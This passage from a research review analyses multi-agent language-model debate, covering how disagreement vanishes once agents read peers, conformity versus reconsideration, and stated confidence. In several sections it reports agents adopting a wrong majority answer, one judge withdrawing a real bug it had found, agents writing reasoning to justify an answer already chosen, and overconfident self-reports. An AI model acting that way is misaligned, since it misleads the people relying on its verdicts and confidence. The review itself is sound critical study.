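| HumanEval | 30.2 | 31.9 | 7.5 | 33.9 |
| MMLU | 58.7 | 60.0 | 28.9 | 64.6 |

The Judger beats a random choice by 1.3 points on average, about a third of the improvement a perfect selector would achieve from the same runs. This is a modest gain for three times the computation. Another version stops as soon as a run looks good enough, which saves computation on easy questions. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it always stopped after the first run.

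Next to majority voting, the Judger looks spectacular, but the voting figures can't be right. On GSM8K, the reported accuracy of the vote falls from 89.5% with one run to 29.3% with two. Zhao and colleagues blame ties, since two runs that disagree have no majority. But an average run was right 88.7% of the time, and at least one of the two was right on 93.8% of questions. Both runs must therefore have been right on

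2 × 88.7 − 93.8 = 83.6%

of the questions. Two right answers agree, so there is no tie to break, and a working vote would score at least 83.6%. Ties could cost it at most 10.2 points. With three runs, the same kind of reasoning shows that at least two were right on 85.7% of questions, yet the reported vote scored 31.5%. Perhaps the program treated differently worded versions of an answer as different answers.

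The comparison with voting therefore gives no evidence that the Judger is better. Voting normally helps, and it did in Choi and colleagues' experiments, but those used different models and tasks, so they don't show that voting would beat the Judger either.

The test is also weak evidence of how well the Judger would work on new questions. The researchers trained it on earlier runs of the same four models (and a fifth) on all six benchmarks, which would include the test questions. They say that freezing the Judger before the test removes any risk of leakage, but they had already trained it on these models' results on these questions. The effect is probably limited, because a question's difficulty doesn't help to choose between two attempts at it.

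A selector could also combine both kinds of evidence. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a rule that used both the frequency of each answer and a language model's assessment raised accuracy from 63.8% to about 71% without changing the candidate answers. Most of the gain came from questions where a wrong answer was more common than the right one. Entropy might be able to replace the language model's assessment in such a rule, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it alongside a working vote.

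## Experiments on votes: how fast disagreement disappears and why

A vote count is cruder than token entropy, but it doesn't change when an agent copies another's wording and keeps its own verdict. Researchers can also count the votes of closed commercial models. In most of these experiments, disagreement largely disappears as soon as agents read one another's answers. A surprising amount also disappears when agents answer again without seeing any other agent's answer.

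### One round of reading

Shu ran a panel of seven judges from seven providers: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. The panel judged 600 solutions to programming problems from the benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Seven other models of varied ability had written the solutions, and the benchmarks' full test suites showed which ones worked.

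In the blind round, each judge called a solution correct or incorrect on its own. In each of three debate rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, each with up to 400 characters of reasoning, without names and in random order, and then judged again. If the software could not read a verdict from even one judge's reply, Shu dropped that solution from then on. This left 291 solutions with complete votes in every round.

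| Round | Unanimous votes | Number of 4–3 votes | Verdicts changed since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

About 93% of the rise in unanimity happened in round 1. Two repeats of that round gave similar results, with 94.0% to 95.3% of votes unanimous. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two solutions out of 291 that could easily be chance.

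### A warning that disappears

The majority was wrong on 24 solutions in the blind round, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of these. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22, all unanimously. Unanimous errors rose from 8 to 22 even though total errors fell. A developer who sent every split vote to a human reviewer would have caught 16 of the 24 errors before the debate and none of the 22 after it.

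However, the warning was weak to begin with, because most blind votes were split. Of the 176 split votes, 16 were wrong (9%), compared with 8 of the 115 unanimous ones (7%). The reviewer would have had to read 176 solutions to find 16 errors, compared with 14 or 15 errors in a random sample of the same size.

Narrow votes were more informative. Across all 600 solutions, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the rest. The 4–3 votes made up 16% of the solutions but accounted for about a third of the errors. Most of the 4–3 votes dropped out before the debate ended, so the 291 remaining solutions understate how useful disagreement can be before agents communicate.

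Shu also tested whether outside evidence could still correct the panel. Each solution was run on a fixed fifth of its tests, and the result replaced each judge's vote in turn. Replacing one vote out of seven can change the outcome only when the vote is 4–3. In the blind round, 8 of the 2,037 replacements changed the majority verdict, all for the better, but they involved only two solutions. After the debate, no replacement changed the verdict.

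The test result lost its influence because it counted as only one vote. A developer could instead reject any solution that fails a test, regardless of the panel's vote. Losing disagreement matters more when outside evidence is too expensive to collect for every case and the developer relies on disagreement to choose which cases to check.

### Agreement without communication

The judges might have converged because their peers had good arguments. To check this, Shu reran round 1 from the same blind verdicts under three other conditions:

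- **Second look:** each judge took another careful look, with no information about its peers.
- **Random labels:** each judge saw six invented verdicts with stock justifications. Each verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", whatever the solution.
- **Labels only:** each judge saw its peers' real verdicts without their reasoning.

The comparison covers the 280 solutions with readable replies in every condition.

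| Condition | Unanimous votes | Share of full debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 43.2% | – |
| Random labels | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Labels only | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Full debate | 93.9% | 100% |

A second look alone produced about four fifths of the rise in agreement. Judges changed nearly the same share of verdicts in every condition, between 10.4% and 11.8%. Random labels produced less agreement than no labels, presumably because they pulled some judges away from the verdict they would otherwise have reached.

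Adding the real reasoning to the real labels raised unanimity by another 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Even this small gain may not come from persuasion, since the full debate also gave judges a longer prompt. But judges had little opportunity to be persuaded, because they saw only short excerpts and had to put their verdict on the first line of the reply, before any written explanation.

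It is less clear why judges from seven companies agree more after a second look. They may have corrected careless mistakes in their first verdicts, or the request to look again may have pushed most of them towards the same default verdict. Either would produce unanimity, but that unanimity would be good evidence that the verdict is right only if the judges had corrected mistakes.

Models can share a bias without talking. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language-model judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Votes within a panel were so strongly correlated that 16 of them carried about as much information as two or three independent votes. Even judges that used different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

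### Who changes, and in which direction

Shu also checked which way judges changed their verdicts in the first debate round, using the 323 solutions with readable votes at that point. Excluding six cases where a judge's peers were tied, 260 of 270 changed verdicts (96.3%) moved towards the peers' majority. One judge had found a real bug but withdrew its objection, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

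The 96.3% shows that the judges that changed their verdicts were mostly in the minority, but not whether they changed to conform. There are only two possible verdicts, so any minority judge that changes its verdict moves towards its peers' majority, whatever its reason. Anything that makes a panel more unanimous, including a second look without peers, will mostly produce changes of this kind.

The random labels should help here, because they are unrelated to the solution. But each label had an 82% chance of being "correct", so about 99% of the random panels that weren't tied leaned towards "correct". Of the verdicts that changed in that condition, 89.5% moved towards the random majority, which mostly means that about nine in ten changes went from "incorrect" to "correct". Judges that simply become more lenient on a second look would produce the same pattern. A better test would use random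 panels that lean each way equally often.

The judges also differed in how easily they changed their verdicts. On the same solutions, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading real peers' judgments, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The seven judges ranked in almost the same order when the labels were random. Shu suggests using invented peers to screen models for susceptibility, but a judge that changes its verdict often may just be unstable.

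### The cases that dropped out

More than half of the 600 solutions are missing from the four-round comparison, and these tended to be the contested ones. Of the 277 that dropped out in round 1, 31.1% had a 4–3 vote in the blind round, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The blind majority was right on 70.8% of the dropped solutions and 92.0% of the others. Shu compares the same solutions across rounds, which avoids the worst error, but the results still come mostly from easy cases.

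Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 failures, so Shu repeated the analysis without it. Unanimity rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, much as before. Shu describes the loss of cases as far smaller in this check, but the number of usable solutions increased only from 291 to 298. The check shows that the collapse in disagreement doesn't depend on one erratic judge, but it reveals little about the missing contested cases.

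We can calculate a lower limit by assuming that every dropped solution stayed split. In that case, 48% of all 600 votes would have been unanimous after three rounds, up from 25% in the blind round. Disagreement would still have fallen, but by much less.

The main experiment also covers only code. A smaller experiment on 141 mathematics problems from MATH-500 gave a similar result. One round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors from 1 to 7. The smaller experiment did not repeat all the controls, so the evidence that a second look produces most of the convergence comes only from code.

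### Separating reconsideration from conformity

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied similar controls to individual agents on multiple-choice questions. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They disagreed on 1,048, of which 1,040 had complete data. With five agents per question, that gives 5,200 agent-question pairs.

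For each pair, the agent answered again in three separate calls, each starting from its first answer. In one it saw nothing from its peers, in another it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. Hao and colleagues then sorted the pairs by what the agent did.

| Category | What the agent did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | Changed its answer without seeing peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
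| Strict conformity | Kept its answer without peers, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Reasoning-only adoption | Kept its answer in both of those calls, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other | Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Stable | Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Reconsideration was therefore about twice as common as strict conformity. Hao and colleagues also report a conformity rate of 29.3%, calculated over only the 3,277 pairs where the agent kept its answer without peers.

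Both conformity figures may be too high, because GPT-4o doesn't always repeat its answers, even at temperature 0. On another benchmark, answers from three identical calls per question differed in 22.4% of comparisons. An agent might, by chance, keep its answer in the no-peer call and change it in the next call. If the new answer happens to match a peer's, the change counts as conformity.

In 1,094 pairs, the agent changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers but not without them. In 581 pairs, it changed its answer without seeing its peers' answers but not after seeing them. If chance alone produced the 581 changes, it should also have produced about 581 of the 1,094, which leaves roughly 510 changes, or 10% of all pairs, due to peer influence. But in some of the 581 pairs, the agent may have kept its answer because its peers supported it, which is also peer influence, so 10% could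 be too low.

The share of changes that need no peers also depends on the model and the prompt, so Shu's four fifths is probably not a general constant. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on disputed questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 48%, when it saw its peers' answers. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider".

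Another experiment gives much clearer evidence that seeing peers' answers influences an agent's own. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it when it saw no peer answers. They then showed the agent four peer answers, without the reasoning behind them, and varied how many were right.

| Right answers among four peers | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
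|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

The questions and the agent's own first answers were the same in every row, so the displayed answers must have caused most of the difference. Bare labels can therefore change an agent's answer, for better or worse. In the real groups, only 11.3% of the agents that were wrong and stable without peers had a majority of correct peers, and 49.2% had no correct peer.

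Conformity did slightly more good than harm. In the 960 cases of strict conformity, agents changed a wrong answer to the right one 349 times, a right answer to a wrong one 295 times, and one wrong answer to another 316 times. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% initially to 42.2% after agents reconsidered and 45.9% after they read their peers' reasoning.

However, the peers did not improve the group's decisions beyond what reconsideration achieved. Majority votes over all 4,900 questions were right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% after either reconsideration or full reasoning. Compared with reconsideration, full reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy can improve without making the majority vote more accurate when agents join a majority that was already right, as in the counting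 model.

Reasoning can also persuade agents when it is wrong. In another test, GPT-4o started with the right answer and saw one peer with a wrong one. It switched to the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave only the answer, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. These rates are far above normal because Hao and colleagues chose questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched less often, in 20.0% of cases with the bare answer and 37.2% with the false argument, and generic text made it less likely to switch.

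Hao and colleagues tested whether making agents resist their peers more would improve accuracy. They selected the 20% of agents most likely to conform and prompted them to think independently. Those agents adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The method could predict which agents would change their answers, but not whether the change would help.

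### When peers make a larger difference

In the twelve-round experiment by Batra and colleagues, only about a third of the groups that disagreed at first became unanimous without peer influence, so peers could account for more of the agreement there than in Shu's panels. In those panels, the second look produced a net gain in unanimous votes equal to 71% of the votes that were initially split.

One likely reason for the gap is temperature. Batra and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0, so an agent can give an unusual answer in any round and break the unanimity. Shu used temperature 0, and agents had only two verdicts to choose from, which makes agreement easier. The choice of questions also matters. Over all 600 questions in the twelve-round test, including those agents agreed on from the start, Qwen3.5-9B reached 99.3% unanimity in debate and 83.6% without peers.

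After three rounds, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common in debate than in the no-peer runs for all three models. The final vote was only 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the blind answers. When the blind majority was wrong, Qwen's debates ended with everyone agreeing on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without peers. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 76% and 43%.

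After twelve rounds of debate on the initially disputed questions, the three agents tended so strongly to be right or wrong together that they counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without peers. A 3–0 vote after a long debate is therefore little stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

Batra and colleagues also tested when agents decide on an answer, by making each agent answer right after reading its peers' responses, before it wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that changed their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed without peers. Much of the reasoning these agents write afterward may therefore justify a choice they have already made.

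Batra and colleagues found that, with Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer shifted the reading agent's preference about twice as much as the bare answer did. This is compatible with Shu's finding that reasoning adds little, because Shu added reasoning to answers that had already produced most of the agreement, whereas Batra and colleagues tested the reasoning alone. An argument usually reveals the answer it supports, so some of the reasoning's effect comes from the answer itself.

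*Silent Dissent* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that an agent has changed its mind when it changes its answer. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in to the majority still represented the premise behind their original answer in their internal activations. This evidence is tentative because one of the study's positive controls failed. Hiding the agent's earlier answer from its prompt also raised the rate of giving in from 8% to 89% in one small Qwen model.

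Reading peers' solutions doesn't always increase agreement. *The Cost of Consensus* measured the average vote share in groups of ten agents on difficult arithmetic problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 83.5% after debate, 73.0% after self-correction without peers and 71.4% when agents read solutions to unrelated problems. With Ministral-3-8B, it was 42.3% after debate, compared with 55.2% after self-correction. Ministral agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' solutions, and the group's accuracy was 20.7% instead of 48.3%. Reading nine other solutions seems to have disrupted these agents' reasoning more than it moved them toward a shared answer.

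Accuracy can also rise as agreement grows. In a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that unanimity and majority accuracy rose together over the first four rounds. This is a counterexample to the pattern in Shu's panels, but it doesn't show that the peers caused the improvement, since the GPT-4o groups of Hao and colleagues also became more accurate when each agent reconsidered alone.

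### Premature agreement in failed debates

Controlled experiments can show what causes agents to converge, but they use simple tasks and fixed procedures. Pitre, Hou and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in more varied debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They ran groups of three to seven agents on eight benchmarks covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, code and questions that combine several facts. The agents were open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and some groups had tools, assigned roles or a supervisor. Most debates outside coding ended when all the agents agreed, or after five rounds.

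Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had more than one round. Pitre and colleagues used GPT-5.4-nano to summarise what went wrong in each of these 3,211 debates and tag the errors with short descriptions and supporting evidence. They merged similar tags and sorted them into error types, adding new types for tags that did not fit, and a debate could have several errors. Three people labelled a sample of 200 debates, and the automatic labels matched their agreed labels fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84 for the detailed error types (1 is a perfect match).

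The pipeline found premature consensus, in which agents agree without properly checking the answer, in 1,913 failed debates (59.6%). It found answer instability, in which the group keeps switching or splitting between answers, in 834 (26.0%), and the related "answer drift", in which answers change without a clear reason, in 790 (24.6%). Failed debates often involved premature agreement, but in a substantial minority the group had trouble settling on an answer.

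These percentages come only from failed debates, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents agree too early in general, or to tell whether early agreement is a warning sign of failure. Pitre and colleagues therefore also examined 500 successful debates and found premature consensus in 20% of them, compared with 71% of failed debates on the same benchmarks.

The apparently large difference may reflect how the two groups were coded. The instructions for coding the failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong, whereas the model looked for errors in the successful debates without knowing the outcome. A coder who knows that the answer was wrong can judge quick agreement premature when a coder without that knowledge would consider it efficient.

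Another part of the study avoids this problem. To train a system that predicts errors, Pitre and colleagues collected 152 pairs of debates, each with one right and one wrong debate on the same question. A language model labelled all 304 debates without access to their outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 (44%), split almost evenly between right and wrong debates. The earlier contrast between 20% and 71% may therefore be due in large part to hindsight or to harder questions among the failures. The 44% isn't a rate for all runs either, because the researchers chose the sample so that half the debates were wrong, and they preferred longer ones.

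Agreement in the blind round was a better sign that the answer was right. When all agents agreed before reading one another's answers and the debate ended there, the answer was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% when they disagreed and went on to further rounds. Easier questions probably explain much of this gap, but for a user who doesn't know which questions are easy, the blind vote still gives some evidence of whether the answer is right.

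## What agents say about their own confidence as they talk

A unanimous vote doesn't show whether the agents are barely convinced or completely sure, so researchers have asked agents how confident they are. In some groups, agents argue for opposing sides and state their chance of winning. In others, they look for the same answer and state how likely it is to be right. Stated confidence usually rises in both kinds of group, but we can tell from the numbers alone that agents are overconfident only when they argue for opposing sides.

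### Debaters on opposing sides

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debate six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time and saw only the speeches from earlier rounds. After each speech, the debater stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

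There were 60 debates between different models and 180 in which a model debated a copy of itself. The table shows the average stated chance of winning, in percent, and the share of debates that ended with both sides putting their own chance above 75%.

| Setting | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies, told they are equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
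| Same, with each side's number shown to the other | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| Copies, told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, and they usually can't both be right to put their own chance above 50%. There is a small exception in a single debate, because each debater has read its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both may have good reason to expect to win. Across all debates, though, half of the debaters lose, so well-calibrated estimates would average 50% in every round, whatever the debaters know. In debates between different models, the average final estimate was 33 percentage points too high.

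This conclusion doesn't depend on who won, which matters because the AI judges were unreliable. They disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates.

The cause of the rise is less clear. Prasad and Nguyen had no control in which a debater gave a new estimate without reading its opponent's speech, so writing another speech for its own side may be enough to make a model more confident. The prompt also affects the size of the rise. When the instructions explicitly told debaters to consider why their opponent could win, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

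These results don't apply directly to agents that revise an answer together. Three such agents can all be right, so they can all be 90% confident without contradiction. Their confidence may also rise for a good reason, such as one of them finding a mistake.

### Agents looking for the same answer

In experiments by Pitre and colleagues, agents gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer and saw their peers' scores. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 5.5 points in debates that ended with a right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong answer. The final averages were 93.1 and 89.3, which implies starting averages of about 87.6 and 78.9. The gap in average confidence between the two groups therefore shrank from about 8.7 points to 3.8.

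Pitre and colleagues suggest that debate can strengthen commitment to an answer even when the answer is wrong. That seems right, but the larger rise in confidence for wrong answers may be mostly because those scores started further below the maximum of 100. In both cases, confidence rose by about half of the distance to 100 (45% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones).

*The Cost of Consensus* has the control that this comparison lacks. It measures the gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers after three rounds, for three small models on two benchmarks. For all six pairs of model and benchmark, the gap was smaller after debate than after self-correction without peers, averaging 2.5 points instead of 4.7. The paper attributes this to conformity, which it says inflates confidence whether or not the answer is right. However, the gap was also about 2.5 points when agents read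 solutions to unrelated problems, which can hardly pull them towards a shared answer. Having other text in the prompt may be enough to make confidence scores less informative about whether an answer is right.

Peers also had little effect on confidence, which stayed within 1.6 points of its level after self-correction. It had little room to rise, because between 79% and 96% of scores in the blind round, depending on the model, were exactly 100. The worst case of overconfidence was Ministral-3-8B on difficult arithmetic, where agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 after debate but were right 14.4% of the time.

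Agents' stated confidence can fall after they see their peers' responses. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested four models and found that average stated confidence fell by 2.93 points when no peer committed to an answer and by 0.33 points when six peers did.

Debate can also correct confident mistakes. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) paired two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 10,112 questions about cause and effect. One model answered, the other checked the answer, and if they disagreed, they debated for up to two more turns. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence.

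The models were generally as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so their confidence scores were little help in spotting these mistakes. Agents did not lower their confidence when they defended an answer against criticism, and they often became more confident when they changed it. The first speaker's prompt included an instruction to be confident, which probably raised the scores. The experiment also has no second-look control, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from reconsideration alone.

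### A weak signal that improves slightly

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used GPT-5.5 Chat, the newest model in these group experiments, for a panel of three agents. The panel decided whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. One agent looked for flaws, one defended the claim, and one checked whether the evidence covered every part of it. They answered alone, read one another's arguments and answered again, and a fixed rule combined their verdicts. Ji ran all six speaking orders on 1,950 items from six benchmarks.

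An agent's confidence in round 2 correlated at +0.69 with its confidence in round 1, but at only +0.10 with whether the verdict was right. Ji concludes that debate preserves confidence more than it aligns confidence with correctness.

The contrast between these correlations is less striking than it looks. Two scores from the same agent on the same item should be similar, whereas correctness is either 0 or 1, so even good confidence scores correlate with it only modestly. For example, if an agent is right 75% of the time and perfectly calibrated, and its confidence scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correlation between its confidence and correctness would be 0.23.

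AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, is easier to interpret. It rose from 0.535 in round 1 to 0.606 in round 2. With this many items, the rise is unlikely to be noise, so confidence became more informative in the second round, although the signal remained weak. Ji's panel doesn't have a control in which agents take a second look without peers either, so we don't know whether the improvement required peers.

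Even after this improvement, a developer couldn't safely accept every high-confidence verdict. Verdicts with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, but those at 0.9 or above were right only about 58% of the time. Part of the reason may be a benchmark that joins four claims and counts the result as supported only if all four are. The panel rejected nearly all of these combined claims and was right about half the time. If it was highly confident in those verdicts, they would lower the accuracy of the group at 0.9 or above.

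The panel's accuracy was between 4.4 points lower and 8.5 points higher than a single agent's, depending on the benchmark. The single agent was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so this comparison doesn't show whether debate helps. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the panel was 1.3 points less accurate than a stronger reasoning model. Second-round arguments were usually close in meaning to what the agents had written in the first round. This fits Ji's view that the agents mostly shifted their threshold for accepting a claim, since they had the same evidence and base model.

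### When deliberation improves the numbers

Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to improve confidence scores through discussion in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*. Their method collects answers and confidence scores from six agents that use different prompts or tools, such as web search or code. A second set of agents then defends these answers, with more agents defending the more common ones. They rate one another's arguments and check factual premises by searching. Each agent reads one argument for its answer and one against, votes again and states a new confidence. The group's confidence is the average of these final scores.

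For each measure, the table compares the group's result with the best result among the other methods the paper lists, mostly using GPT-3.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

| Task | ECE, group | ECE, best other | Brier, group | Brier, best other |
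|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.213 | 0.620 |
| Trivia | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Science | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| Dates | 0.055 | 0.092 | 0.130 | 0.162 |
| Business ethics | 0.132 | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.163 |

The group has the lowest ECE on four of the six tasks but the lowest Brier score on only two. On science and ambiguous questions, its confidence matches its average accuracy better than the alternatives' confidence matches theirs, yet its Brier score is worse. This can happen when confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, or when the answers are less accurate. The method also adds tools and fact-checking, so the gains can't all be credited to discussion.

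Forecasting is a cleaner test because the answer is itself a probability. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three agents 202 yes/no questions about future events. Each agent made a forecast, read all three forecasts with their reasoning, and then updated its own. The group's forecast was the median.

When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together with the same background information, their log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to what actually happened, so the geometric mean of those probabilities rose slightly, from 60.6% to 61.8%. The improvement had a p-value of 0.017, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the study's four comparisons. Calibration curves showed no clear change.

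Groups of three copies of one model did not improve, although they followed the same procedure and had the same chance to reconsider. This suggests that the gain in mixed groups, if real, came from reading a different model's forecast rather than from reconsidering.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found the same dependence on mixed groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rate 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. For each paper, the agents gave separate ratings from 1 to 10, discussed it in messages of about seven words, agreed on a joint rating and then rated it again privately.

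The agreed rating predicted the human reviewers' decision better, as measured by Brier score, than the average of the group's first three ratings. The private ratings also improved. Both effects were small (0.25 and 0.19 standard deviations). The paper reports much larger effects for whole crowds, but these come from comparing thousands of overlapping random samples of the same ratings, which greatly exaggerates how certain the result is.

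### Sharing and combining confidence

Agents can also use one another's confidence during the discussion. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1-70B or Phi-4 and attached a confidence score from 0 to 100 to every message. Agents either stated their own scores or had them computed from the probabilities of their answer tokens. The researchers prompted agents to pay special attention to these scores. In some versions, the researchers first rescaled the scores using questions with known answers.

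Averaged over the two pairs and four benchmarks, accuracy was 72.7% without confidence scores, 75.1% with raw stated scores and 76.3% with rescaled ones. Part of the gain may come from tie-breaking, because a pair that disagreed chose between its answers at random without scores but took the more confident agent's answer with them. With rescaled scores, however, each agent's own final answers also became more accurate in every comparison, by 1.0 to 6.4 points, which tie-breaking can't explain.

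The scores were most useful before the agents talked. On MMLU with Phi-4, when one agent was right and the other wrong, the right one had the higher rescaled token-probability score 66.8% of the time in the blind round and 57.5% after one round of debate. With raw scores, the figure fell from 60.8% to 27.3%, so after that round it would have been better to choose the agent with the lower raw score. The debate may not have made the scores themselves worse, because the disagreements that remain after a round are probably harder.

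Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, try to produce a single confidence score for the final answer of a pair of agents. They tested 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Each agent answers, reads the other's reasoning and answers again. Their method calibrates every confidence score on questions with known answers, then keeps an agent's first answer unless the exchange raised the agent's confidence by more than a learned threshold.

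The next step combines the two remaining scores, c₁ and c₂. If the agents agree and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is

c = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If two agents give the same answer with confidence scores of 0.8 and 0.7, the combined confidence is 0.56/0.62, or 0.90. If they disagree, the method takes the more confident agent's answer and gives it a confidence of 0.24/0.38, or 0.63.

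Agents that have just read each other's reasoning are hardly independent, so Elahi and colleagues multiply the combined log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), by a discount w. They chose w separately for each setting, using questions with known answers. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the example, the median discount lowers the combined confidence from 0.90 to 0.81, so the second agent's agreement adds only 0.01 to the first agent's 0.80.

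For stated confidence, the discount reduced average ECE from 0.112 to 0.063. It can't improve the ranking of answers, because it shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor. To measure ranking, Elahi and colleagues discard the least confident answers step by step and average the accuracy of those that remain. On yes/no reading questions, this average was 7.6 points higher than for the best single agent, while the F1 score, which measures how good the answers are, rose by only 0.5, so most of the gain must come from better ranking. On MMLU, the two gains were 4.0 and 3.4 points, so much of the improvement may come from better answers.

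Combining the agents' first answers without an exchange worked less well, which suggests that the second set of scores contains useful information. Elahi and colleagues did not test whether a second answer written without an exchange would help as much.

They also tested Lin and Hooi's method with stated confidence, and it did worse than the best single agent on four of the five benchmarks. Its F1 scores were close to those of ordinary debate on all five, so showing agents the confidence scores seems to have made little difference. The conflict may come from the tasks, since three of the five involve judging stance or hate speech, where the right label is often debatable. It may also come from the models, which were smaller. Zhu and colleagues instead trained agents to state confidence well and to use it.

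### Where stated confidence is useful

Stated confidence can reveal doubt that a vote does not record. If three forecasters all answer yes, the vote is unanimous whether they give the event a 55% or a 95% chance. A stated probability also refers directly to the answer, whereas token entropy depends partly on how the answer is worded.

How useful stated confidence is depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models that answer alone, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, but 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Results from agents that almost always report 100 may therefore be weak evidence about groups built from better-calibrated models. None of the group experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

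Stated confidence is least trustworthy when an agent has a side to defend, when nearly all its scores are close to the maximum, or when it has just adopted a peer's answer. The GPT-4o agents studied by Hao and colleagues gave nearly all their scores close to the maximum even before they had read anything from their peers. Over 24,500 first answers, their stated confidence averaged 99.5 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong. The scores were also a weak predictor of which agents would conform. On disputed questions, initial confidence averaged 96.7 for agents that later conformed to a peer's answer and 97.4 for agents that never changed their answer.

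## How the communication topology changes certainty

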